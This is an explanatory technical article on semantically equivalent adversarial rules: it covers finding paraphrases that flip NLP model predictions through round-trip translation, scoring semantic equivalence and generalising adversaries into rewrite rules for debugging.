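# Semantically equivalent adversarial rules mined from round-trip translation

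## The problem: models that change their answer when a question is reworded

A semantically equivalent adversarial rule is a search-and-replace rule that rewords sentences without changing their meaning and causes a language-processing model to get some of them wrong. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced such rules and begins with an example from reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a paragraph. The paragraph is about several high-profile cases in the United States that drew attention to misconduct by teachers. When asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" is contracted to "What's", it answers "teacher misconduct", which is wrong because the misconduct came before the publicity.

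Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find failures of this kind automatically and then repair them. Their program translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English to produce candidate rewordings. It scores how close each candidate is in meaning to the original, then tests the close ones on the model. A rewording that keeps the meaning but changes the model's prediction is a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA). Each SEA applies to a single sentence. From many SEAs, the program derives general rules (SEARs) such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN", drops those that too often change the meaning, and picks a small set of the rest for a person to accept or reject. The researchers then apply the accepted rules to the training examples, keep the labels unchanged, and retrain the model on both the original and rewritten examples.

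The word NOUN in that rule is a part-of-speech tag, a label for a word's grammatical class. Software (here, a library called spaCy) tags every word in a sentence, so a rule can match a whole class of words instead of a single word. "What NOUN → Which NOUN" turns "What color is the tray?" into "Which color is the tray?", and it also applies to "What animal" or "What sport". NOUN is a coarse tag. Finer ones include VBZ, for third-person singular present verbs such as "is" or "has", and WP, for pronouns such as "what" or "who". The rule that covers the opening case is "What VBZ → What's". Tags can make a rule too broad. "Causes" is also a VBZ, so this rule, taken literally, would turn "What causes precipitation to fall?", a sample question from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, into "What's precipitation to fall?"

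### Oversensitivity, and why test accuracy misses it

Oversensitivity is a model's tendency to change its answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Ribeiro and colleagues took the concern from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which contrasts it with the opposite weakness, overstability, where a model fails to notice that a small change has altered the meaning. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". These sentences share most of their words but describe different events, and an overstable model treats them as the same.

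Jia and Liang went on to test overstability. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph, for example, names John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. They also considered testing oversensitivity directly by paraphrasing the input, but decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and software that paraphrased with high precision was hard to build. Ribeiro and colleagues took up this problem a year later.

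Models with these weaknesses had scored well on the usual test, and the reason is visible in the formula for it. Developers hold back part of the data during training and measure the average score on that part. In Jia and Liang's notation, for a model $f$ and a test set $D_{\text{test}}$ of paragraphs $p$, questions $q$ and correct answers $a$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big((p,q,a),f\big),$$

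where $v$ scores the model's answer against the correct one. Each question enters the sum once, in whatever wording its writer happened to choose. If the test set contains "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model gets full credit for it, and no term in the sum depends on what the model would have done with "What's". Jia and Liang's alternative, adversarial accuracy, puts an altered example $A(p,q,a,f)$ in place of each original, where $A$ is a procedure that may consult the model and look for the alteration that hurts it most. They ask two things of $A$: a person must still judge the stated answer correct for the altered example, and the altered example must be in some sense close to the original.

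Even a large test set can contain too few contractions and other variants to lower a model's average score much, because of how the questions are collected. The opening case uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 Wikipedia articles and divided them at random, 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test. Crowdworkers in the United States or Canada wrote all the questions, through one interface and under one set of instructions. Any phrasing they seldom used is therefore rare both in the training questions, where the model might have learned it, and in the test questions, where a failure would have shown. The people who later use the system don't follow those instructions, so they may use such phrasings more often. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kayur Patel and others for the general point that practitioners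 consistently overestimate how well their models generalise, because they usually gather test data in the same way as training data.

The scoring also understates the error. SQuAD's more lenient measure, the F1 score, gives partial credit for words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. The answer "teacher misconduct" has two of the five words in "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct", so it would score about 0.57 out of 1 even if the test set included the contracted question.

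### Small changes in images and in text

The idea of searching for a small change to the input that changes a model's answer comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest alteration that would make it give a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a target label $l$, they looked for the change $r$ with the smallest length $\|r\|_2$ such that $f(x+r)=l$ and the altered pixels stayed between 0 and 1. They found such changes for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, though the pictures looked almost the same as before. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe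 these alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case". Researchers still study the effect, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The image experiments assume, as Szegedy and colleagues state explicitly, that changes too small to see do not normally alter an image's class, so the original label stays correct. An experimenter can therefore measure the size of the change, $\|r\|_2$, keep it small, and count every changed prediction as an error without asking anyone to check the label.

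Readers can see any edit to a text, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while replacing "movie" with "film" changes every letter of the word but leaves the sense of a review alone. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", and note that the model ought to change its prediction there. So a changed prediction on a reworded sentence doesn't show a fault in the model unless someone has established that the meaning stayed the same. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore needed a way to estimate closeness in meaning automatically for thousands of sentences. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, a write-up of a Stanford reading group's discussion, notes that linguists have no precise and objective definition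 of meaning, and that "equivalent" in the 2018 work by Ribeiro and colleagues means what crowdworkers judged equivalent.

### Bugs and attacks

Another way to carry the image experiments over to text was to change letters. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with HotFlip, a method that swaps single characters. When "mood" became "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, a classifier moved the item from World news to Science and Technology. Ribeiro and colleagues show that a character swap also works on their opening example, where "What haL been the result of this publicity?" gets the same wrong answer as "What's been", but they object that the altered question is nonsensical.

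That seems too strong. Most readers will take "haL" for a slip and read on, and Ebrahimi and colleagues have evidence that such changes have little effect on people. They gave crowdworkers 600 news items, half of them altered to fool the classifier, and the median worker's accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. A better objection is that hardly anyone would write "haL". In the slides for their talk on the paper, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh sort changes by whether a person would notice them and whether they are likely to occur. Noise in an image goes unnoticed but is unlikely outside a deliberate attack. Stray spaces in the middle of a word are noticeable and also unlikely. The slides describe a change from "What" to "Which" at the start of a question as a "Bug, and likely in the real world".

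People do mistype, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp. But HotFlip computes which letter change will most harm the model's prediction, and people seldom make that exact typo by chance. Contractions and synonyms, by contrast, are common in everyday writing.

This explains the word "debugging" in the paper's title. Ribeiro and colleagues regard adversarial images as more of a security problem than a bug, because a doctored picture reaches the model only if an attacker puts it there. Someone who types "What's" isn't attacking the system, but gets a worse answer. Developers facing an attacker have to defend against whatever the attacker tries next, whereas to fix a bug they need a precise description of it, which a rule such as "What VBZ → What's" is meant to provide. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the word "adversary", which still fits the search because it goes through harmless rewordings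 and keeps those on which the model fails.

### The three systems

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for such bugs in three systems, each with a different job.

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, the reading-comprehension model in the opening case. BiDAF compares every word of the question with every word of the paragraph, then estimates the probability that the answer starts at each position in the paragraph and the probability that it ends there. It chooses the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities. This method suits SQuAD because every correct answer in that dataset is a stretch of the paragraph.

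The second system answers questions about photographs. Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) collected 327,939 question-answer pairs on 47,300 images for *Visual7W* and divided them into two types. "Telling" questions begin with what, where, when, who, why or how and offer four answers in words. "Pointing" questions begin with "which" and offer four regions of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues used the telling model, a network that reads the question word by word while shifting its attention over parts of the picture. Its training data contained no questions that begin with "Which".

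Ribeiro and colleagues used fastText for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) built fastText to be fast and simple, as described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. It turns words and pairs of neighbouring words into lists of numbers, averages them and passes the average to a linear classifier, so it captures little word order beyond the pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on the Rotten Tomatoes collection from Pang and Lee's *Seeing stars* (2005). The collection has 10,662 snippets, each labelled with the verdict of the review it came from. They tested it on sentences from another website, IMDB, which Kotzias (2015) had selected for *Sentiment Labelled Sentences* to be clearly positive or negative.

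All three designs date from 2015 and 2016 and are small by present standards; BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters. They have very little in common internally, but the method works with all of them because it treats each one as a black box. It submits a sentence $x$ and uses only the prediction $f(x)$. HotFlip, by contrast, is a white-box method that needs the model's gradients. It uses them to estimate how much the model's error would grow if a given letter changed, and can estimate the most harmful swap from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

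A black-box search has no such guidance. Nie calls it trial and error: the program proposes a rewording, checks the answer, and tries another. It works on any model that accepts text, even if outsiders can only send questions and read the answers. But it finds only the failures that its candidate rewordings trigger, so a model that passes on every candidate may still fail on another phrasing. Ribeiro and colleagues used machine translation to generate the candidates.

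## Paraphrase by round-trip translation and the score for closeness in meaning

Researchers used translation to find paraphrases well before neural translators existed. In *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005) assumed that two English phrases mean the same if they share a foreign translation. They used the proceedings of the European Parliament, where each English sentence has a German counterpart. The German phrase "unter kontrolle" corresponds to "under control" in one pair of sentences and to "in check" in another. It acts as a pivot, making "in check" a candidate paraphrase of "under control".

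A phrase usually has several translations, and more than one of them may lead back to the same candidate. Bannard and Callison-Burch therefore add up the routes. For an English phrase $e_1$, a candidate $e_2$ and every foreign phrase $f$ that translates $e_1$,

$$p(e_2\mid e_1)=\sum_f p(f\mid e_1)\,p(e_2\mid f).$$

They estimate both factors by counting. The second, for instance, is the number of times $e_2$ corresponds to $f$ in the collection, divided by the number of times any English phrase corresponds to $f$.

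The premise can fail when a phrase is ambiguous. The candidates for "at work" include "at the workplace" and "employment", but also "operate" and "holding", because a force can be at work in the economy just as a person can be at work in an office. The German text has different phrases for these senses, but the sum over $f$ puts all the candidates in one list. Bannard and Callison-Burch substituted the top candidates for 46 phrases into real sentences, and two native speakers judged 48.9% of the results correct in both meaning and grammar. The figure rose to 57.0% when the researchers allowed only candidates that shared the German phrase found in that sentence's own translation. This restriction requires a translation of the sentence, which a program that starts from the English alone does not have.

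The ambiguity can also lie in the pivot language. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, give the Spanish sentence "Irá a la escuela", which has no pronoun and so translates both "He will go to school" and "She will go to school". The two English sentences share a good translation but differ in meaning, so the premise is false as it stands. A safer version would require the two sentences to have the same translations with the same probabilities, including less likely ones that state the pronoun. Ormazabal and colleagues note that sentences virtually never meet this strict condition in practice, and they train a model on a relaxed form of it.

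### From one pivot sentence to many

Ribeiro and colleagues adopted the paraphraser from *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata, 2017), which applies pivoting to whole sentences. A neural translator of that period had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder gave every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

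The simplest round trip translates an English sentence $E_1$ into one French sentence $F$ and then translates $F$ back. Since the second translator sees only $F$, the probability of a paraphrase $E_2$ is

$$P(E_2\mid E_1,F)=P(E_2\mid F),$$

and $E_1$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. Whatever the French sentence fails to express is lost, and if $F$ is a bad translation, every paraphrase inherits its error. Mallinson and colleagues point out that sentences in two languages rarely match one to one, so some loss is normal.

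Their remedy is to go through many pivot sentences at once. The first translator produces its $K$ most probable translations $F_1,\dots,F_K$ by beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the best partial sentences at every step instead of only one. Each translation gets a weight equal to its probability $P(F_i\mid E_1)$, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The program then runs one decoder per translation, all writing the same English sentence together. For the word in position $t$, it combines their probabilities:

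$$P(y_t=w\mid y_{<t},F_1,\dots,F_K)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(F_i\mid E_1)\,P(y_t=w\mid y_{<t},F_i),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the English words written so far. Suppose there are two French translations with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and that after "The weather is" their decoders give "great" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The program chooses a word from the combined distribution and feeds it to every decoder, so that they all continue from the same beginning.

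With two pivot languages, the program computes the combined distribution separately for each language and takes the unweighted average of the two. The probability of a whole paraphrase, $P(E_2\mid E_1)$, is the product of these averaged probabilities over all its words.

Mallinson and colleagues tested the probabilities on 26,455 pairs of words and short phrases, each rated for similarity by five people. They measured agreement by Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With German and Czech as pivot languages and up to 200 pivots, $\rho$ was 0.53. An earlier team had reached 0.41 on the same ratings with the older method, which pivots over tables of phrases. Most of the gain came from using more pivots rather than more languages. With French alone, using many pivots instead of one raised $\rho$ from 0.30 to 0.46, whereas three languages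 with one pivot each gave only 0.34.

These correlations are modest, and they were measured on items much shorter than the questions and reviews that Ribeiro and colleagues needed to reword. The sample sentences from Mallinson and colleagues are more informative. "What is a beverage that starts with the letter p?" became "What is a drink that begins with the letter p?", which is what a search for harmless rewordings needs. But "How do you make a pina colada?" became "How do you do a Pina colada?", and the paraphrase of a report that 60% of the land in Inner Mongolia is desert contained the statement that "60% of the desert is desert".

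### Why the raw probability will not do

Ribeiro and colleagues considered measuring closeness in meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They objected that such measures do not explicitly penalize unnatural sentences or readily produce new sentences, whereas a translation model does both. In the slides for their talk, "Good movie!" is translated into Portuguese as "Bom filme!" and into French as "Bon film!", and the decoders that translate back into English give "Good film" a probability of 0.34 and "Movie good" only 0.001. The second has the right words, but a decoder trained on English text seldom puts them in that order.

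The difficulty is that the probabilities for one sentence are not on the same scale as those for another. For a given $x$, the values of $P(x'\mid x)$ over all possible English sentences $x'$ must add up to one. If $x$ has many good paraphrases, they divide that total among them and each gets a small share. A sentence with only one good paraphrase may give it a large share, though it is no closer in meaning. To see what would fix this, write the probability as an unscaled weight $w(x,x')$ divided by the total weight $Z(x)$ of all candidates:

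$$P(x'\mid x)=\frac{w(x,x')}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ differs from sentence to sentence, but it is the same for every candidate of one sentence, including $x$ itself, which the round trip may well return unchanged. Dividing by the probability of that outcome therefore removes it:

$$\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}=\frac{w(x,x')}{w(x,x)}.$$

The semantic score of Ribeiro and colleagues is this ratio with a ceiling of 1:

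$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right).$$

When the translation models give a rewording a higher probability than $x$ itself, the ceiling limits its score to that of full equivalence.

Ribeiro and colleagues worked through two short inputs in their slides:

| Original $x$ | Candidate $x'$ | $P(x'\mid x)$ | $S(x,x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good movie | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
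| Good movie | Great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Replacing "good" with "great" has a raw probability of 0.20 for the single word and 0.10 for the phrase, so a cut-off of 0.15 would accept the replacement in the first case and reject it in the second. The semantic score is 0.29 in both cases. The raw probability of 0.34 for "Good film" is also misleading, because it looks low but is close to the 0.35 for "Good movie" itself.

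### The translators and the threshold

To compute the score, Ribeiro and colleagues trained their own translators using the default settings of OpenNMT, a free software package. They trained the English–Portuguese models on 2 million sentence pairs and the English–French models on 1 million, taken from the European Parliament proceedings, news and other sources. This was little data even at the time, since Mallinson and colleagues had trained their English–French models on 39 million pairs. Parliamentary debate is also unlike film reviews or questions about photographs.

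The score is a matter of degree, but the definition of a semantically equivalent adversary needs a yes or a no. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore count $x'$ as equivalent to $x$ whenever $S(x,x')\geq\tau$, and they let crowdworkers' judgments determine $\tau$. The workers looked at candidate adversaries and judged whether each one kept the meaning. Any value of $\tau$ splits these candidates into a group above it and a group below it. If a share $p$ of a group is equivalent, the entropy of the group is

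$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the workers' verdict is the same for every member and 1 when the group is half and half. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the $\tau$ that made the entropy of the split as low as possible, and it came out at 0.0008.

This threshold is very permissive, since it accepts a rewording up to 1,250 times less probable than getting the original sentence back. The figures in the slides may be only illustrative, but even "Movie good" passes on them, with a score of 0.001 / 0.35, or about 0.003, more than three times the threshold. Minimising entropy finds the best available threshold, but many wrong candidates may still score above it.

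A much higher threshold would have excluded most thorough rewordings, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If a rewording changes one word and leaves the probabilities of the others alone, the new word can be 1,250 times less probable than the old one and the sentence will still pass. If it changes ten words, each new word can on average be only about half as probable as the one it replaces, since $0.5^{10}$ is already close to 0.001. Added words lower the product further. The threshold is therefore lax towards small edits and fairly strict towards thorough rewriting. Ribeiro and colleagues left it low and relied on people to reject what should not have passed, including whole rules that altered the meaning.

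### What the score favours

The method tends to make small edits. The rewordings that fooled the models differed from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about photographs and 9.0 for review sentences. When crowdworkers tried to fool the same models by hand, their rewordings differed by 18.1 and 43.3 characters. The program changed only "kind" to "sort" in "What kind of meat is on the boy's plate?". Crowdworkers turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" and "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasers built on neural translation tend to keep a sentence's structure and so miss adversaries that change it.

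Ormazabal and colleagues took 993 sentences from Chinese news that had been translated into English, and translated them into French and back. They used self-BLEU, an overlap score that is 100 for an exact copy, to measure how much of the wording survived. Round trips that used beam search scored 51.1, against 18.1 for a second human translation. Crowdworkers rated those same round trips best for meaning and fluency and worst for variety, so much of the fidelity came from copying. An older kind of pivoting, which looks for existing sentences with a common translation, also misses most of the paraphrases people write. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (2021), only 6% of the Finnish paraphrase pairs that people had collected shared an English source segment in a large set of film subtitles. Those pairs averaged 3.8 words and punctuation marks, against 8.4 for the whole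 collection. The 6% figure doesn't apply directly to neural translators, which can write sentences that are in no collection, but it gives an idea of how many paraphrases can't be found through a shared translation.

The second bias is towards common words, and here Ormazabal and colleagues supply an explanation. Start with the sum over pivot sentences $y$, and use Bayes' rule to replace $P(x'\mid y)$ with $P(y\mid x')P(x')/P(y)$:

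$$P(x'\mid x)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,P(x'\mid y)=P(x')\underbrace{\sum_y\frac{P(y\mid x)\,P(y\mid x')}{P(y)}}_{M(x,x')}.$$

The factor $M(x,x')$ is large when the two sentences have probable translations in common, and it is the same in both directions. It is the part that concerns meaning. The other factor, $P(x')$, is simply how common the candidate is as an English sentence. Putting this into the semantic score gives

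$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\;\frac{P(x')}{P(x)}\cdot\frac{M(x,x')}{M(x,x)}\right).$$

The equation is exact only if the outward and return translators agree perfectly, which separately trained models do not, but it shows where the bias comes from. A rewording ten times as common as the original gets the full score of 1 even if its translations overlap with the original's only a tenth as much as the original's overlap with themselves. Dividing by $P(x\mid x)$ corrects for scale but does not remove this bias toward common wordings.

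A different divisor would remove the factor $P(x')$. *NMTScore* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) divides the probability of the candidate by the probability that a round trip starting from the candidate would return the candidate. Both quantities contain $P(x')$, so it cancels in the idealised case. Mallinson and colleagues had already included a similar term in a later stage of their scoring, because rare sentences were getting low probabilities whatever the source sentence was. *NMTScore* also takes the geometric mean of the word probabilities, so that long sentences do not score lower just because of their length, and averages the scores for the two directions.

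Ribeiro and colleagues' choice of divisor may still be right, because $P(x')$ also keeps "Movie good" down at 0.001. They wanted rewordings that people might actually write, and a score that ignored how common a sentence is would be less effective at screening out unnatural ones. The same term produces both the preference for common words and the check on naturalness, so a user of the method cannot have the check without some of the preference.

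Vamvas and Sennrich also tested their pivot score on sentence pairs with nearly the same words. It told paraphrases from non-paraphrases with 74.0% accuracy, averaged over five languages, while two embedding-based measures reached 57.9% and 59.4%. One of the embedding-based measures gave "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" a similarity of 1.00. A variant of the translation score gave this pair 0.67 and the correct paraphrase "Flights to Florida from New York" slightly more, 0.71. It could handle a change of word order or an abbreviation alone, but not both together. "Flights to Florida from NYC", also a correct paraphrase, got 0.53, below the reversed journey. The comparison suggests that a translation score is better at detecting small changes that alter the meaning than at recognising paraphrases whose wording differs more.

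A third weakness is that the pivot translation can be ambiguous. Adding a second pivot language gives only limited protection, because averaging the probabilities excludes a word only if both languages exclude it. Portuguese, like Spanish, often omits the subject pronoun, and French does not. Suppose the Portuguese decoder gives "He" and "She" a probability of 0.5 each, while the French decoder gives "He" 1 and "She" 0. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25. If the rest of the sentence is equally probable after either pronoun, the rewording that changes "He" to "She" gets a score of 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33, which is over 400 times the threshold. Ormazabal and colleagues show that keeping only the $K$ best translations can make the problem worse, because the most probable translation may leave the gender open while a discarded, less probable one specifies it.

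### Round trips with the translators of 2026

Ribeiro and colleagues attributed their scorer's errors to paraphrasing being "still an active area of research", and they restricted the method to single sentences because the models of 2018 translated longer texts inaccurately. For widely used languages, that limitation has largely gone. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated 200 English texts, including research abstracts and other passages of several sentences, through chains of four languages, such as Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish, and then back into English. A separate language model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, with 80 as the pass mark. On the three chains of well-resourced languages, Google's Gemini-3-Flash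 passed 97.0% of the time after five successive translations, compared with the two needed in the 2018 method.

The pass mark is lenient for a method meant to find bugs. If the count starts at 100, a passage can contain four errors that alter the meaning and still pass, yet a single such error can mean that a model was right to change its answer. The results also depend heavily on the language and the type of text. On chains that included languages such as Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, Gemini-3-Flash fell to 59.2% and the next best model to 32.0%. Informal writing was the hardest category, with an average of 30.8% over all 22 model configurations and all chains, against 61.5% for passages that tested plain literal meaning. Film reviews are closer to informal writing. In a separate set of deliberately difficult sentences, Gemini-3-Flash passed 68.8% of those with ambiguous words and 65.6%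 of those with idioms, so the problem that Bannard and Callison-Burch had with "at work" is smaller now but still present.

A better translator does not necessarily produce more rewordings. A perfect round trip could return every sentence unchanged, and so find no adversaries. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) repeated round trips up to 50 times, using each result as the next input. They describe a single trip with the same sum over pivot sentences that Bannard and Callison-Burch had used for phrases. Google Translate was almost deterministic, so it produces little more than one rewording of a given sentence per pivot language. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that picks its words partly at random, kept producing new variants. This variety would help a search for adversaries, but it makes the semantic score harder to compute if the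 user sees only the text and not its probabilities. If the score were estimated by counting samples, a rewording exactly at the 2018 threshold would appear about once for every 1,250 times the original came back.

It is less clear how much the translators contributed to the paraphrases' closeness to the original sentence structure. Beam search encourages copying, and sampling reduces it. In tests by Ormazabal and colleagues, self-BLEU for round trips dropped from 51.1 to 41.4 when the return translator sampled its words, with some loss of fidelity. The choice of pivot language matters too. Portuguese and French are fairly close to English in word order. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, chose Japanese for their round trips because earlier work had found that languages unrelated to English give more varied paraphrases.

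Translation models newer than those of 2018 still favour common wording. Clark and colleagues used a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters to reword texts by recent language models, sentence by sentence, to see which habits of style disappeared when the content stayed the same. For nearly all the leading language models, the round trip reduced the number of word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection. It also generally reduced the use of nouns as verbs, as in "calendar it", and of inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. Relative clauses with "that" became more frequent, and those without it less so. One would expect these changes from the factor $P(x')$. Because a round trip tends to move a sentence towards ordinary English, a program that relies on it will seldom test a model on unusual phrasing, however good the translators are.

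Clark and colleagues treat the round trip as preserving meaning. That is probably good enough for counting constructions over a large body of text, but it may not be for a single sentence. The scoring guide of *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation by language models, includes an example in which a speaker hints that someone is a liar without saying so. A version that begins "I'm not formally accusing him of lying" gets 5 out of 5. "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" gets 3 because it loses the hint, although the literal statement is nearly the same. Whether such a loss matters depends on the task. A system that looks for the figures in a document should give the same answer for both versions, while one that judges the speaker's attitude might rightly give different answers.

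## From one changed answer to a reusable rewrite rule

With the semantic score $S$ and its threshold $\tau$ in hand, Ribeiro and colleagues could define an adversary in one line. They let $\mathrm{SemEq}(x,x')$ equal 1 if $S(x,x')\geq\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{SEA}(x,x')=\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{SemEq}(x,x')=1\ \text{ and }\ f(x)\neq f(x')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and for 0 when it fails. A harmless rewording that leaves the answer alone gets 0, and so does one that changes the answer by changing the question.

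This definition doesn't include the correct answer, so a rewording that turned a wrong answer into the right one would also satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by searching only inputs that the model originally gets right. If $f(x)$ is correct and $x'$ means the same as $x$, a different answer to $x'$ is a mistake, at least where the question has only one correct answer. A more recent definition, in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), requires $f(x')\neq y^*$, where $y^*$ is the correct label. It also sets three separate conditions on the wording: a similarity score above a threshold, a yes-or-no check that the core assertion is the same, and another for grammar and natural flow. The 2018 method uses the single score $S$ for all three.

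Using $\neq$ also requires a way to tell whether two predictions differ. This is easy for a label such as "positive" or a choice among four answers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, therefore limit the method to models that assign a text to a class. That limit is slightly too strict, since BiDAF returns a stretch of the paragraph, which is also easy to compare. But a chatbot that writes its answer freely will change a few words after almost any rewording of the input, and sometimes even when the input stays the same, so the definition would need a looser test of difference for such models.

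### Searching around one sentence

The translators propose rewordings by beam search, and the program puts them to the model in order of falling score. It stops when the prediction changes or when the score drops below $\tau$. In the slides for their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues show the search at work on a photograph and the question "What color is the tray?", which the model answers with "Pink":

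| Change to the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| none | Pink |
| "colour" in place of "color" | Green |
| "Which" in place of "What" | Green |
| "it" in place of "the tray" | Green |
| "the" left out | Pink |
| "How" in place of "What" | Green |

A developer who wants only one adversary can stop at the British spelling. It is the closest rewording that changes the answer, or in symbols

$$\arg\max_{x'\in\Pi_x} S(x,x')\,\mathrm{SEA}(x,x'),$$

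where $\Pi_x$ is the set of rewordings of $x$. To find rules, the program goes on and collects several adversaries for the same question.

The rewrites get worse further down the list. Ribeiro and colleagues consider "What color is it?" close enough to be useful, which is debatable because if the photograph shows several objects, "it" could refer to another one, and "Green" might be a fair answer. They discard the "How color" version as ungrammatical. "What color is tray?" is ungrammatical too, but the model still answers "Pink", so clumsy wording alone does not explain the changed answers.

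Repeating this for every question in a validation set can produce a long list of pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that people would have the time or patience to read many of them, or would generalise well from those they did read, so they had the program generalise from the pairs instead.

### Deriving candidate rules

A rule has the form $r=(a\to c)$. It replaces the first match of the pattern $a$, the antecedent, with $c$, the consequent. Applying $r$ to a sentence $x$ gives the sentence $r(x)$. If $r$ is "movie → film", then $r$("Great movie!") is "Great film!", and "a movie about a movie star" becomes "a film about a movie star". A sentence without a match stays the same.

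Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the derivation with the question "What color is it?" and its adversary "Which color is it?". The program first finds the shortest run of consecutive words that it must replace to turn the original question into the adversary. Only the first word differs, so the resulting rule is "What → Which".

Next, the method adds candidate rules that include the word before the change, the word after it, or both. Nothing comes before "What", so the only new candidate here is "What color → Which color".

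Finally it replaces words in the antecedent with part-of-speech tags, in every combination. This gives rules such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN", "WP color → Which color" and "WP NOUN → Which NOUN". A tag can appear in the consequent only if it matches one in the antecedent, because the program has to copy the word from there. When the program applies "What NOUN → Which NOUN" to "What animal is that?", it matches NOUN to "animal" and writes "Which animal". The rule "WP is → WP's" copies the pronoun, so it covers both "What is" and "Who is". Nie includes "What color → WP color" in a worked example of this step, but that rule can't be used because WP has no matching tag on the left.

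One adversary can produce many candidates because each word of the antecedent can appear as itself, as a fine tag or as a coarse tag. A one-word pattern has up to 3 versions and a two-word pattern up to 9, so the example above yields at most 12 candidates. A one-word change in the middle of a sentence yields up to 3 + 9 + 9 + 27 = 48, since the pattern can include neither neighbour, either one, or both.

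Most of these are poor rules. "What → Which" is too broad. It works on "What color is it?" but turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", and Ribeiro and colleagues give "Which was I thinking?" as another failure. "What color → Which color" avoids such sentences but is too narrow. It doesn't cover questions about animals, sports or types of road sign, so a person would have to review a separate rule for each noun to learn one fact about the model. "What NOUN → Which NOUN" covers all of these and doesn't change "What is he doing?", because "is" isn't a noun. It has exceptions, such as "What time is it?", which becomes the odd "Which time is it?", but they are much rarer than the exceptions to "What → Which".

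### Filtering for meaning

The program has to make this choice without a person to point out that "Which is he doing?" is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues set three demands for the rules it shows to people: they should keep the meaning, produce many adversaries and not repeat one another. The demand about meaning is a filter that each rule must pass on its own:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{SemEq}(x,r(x))\big]\geq 1-\delta,\qquad \delta=0.1.$$

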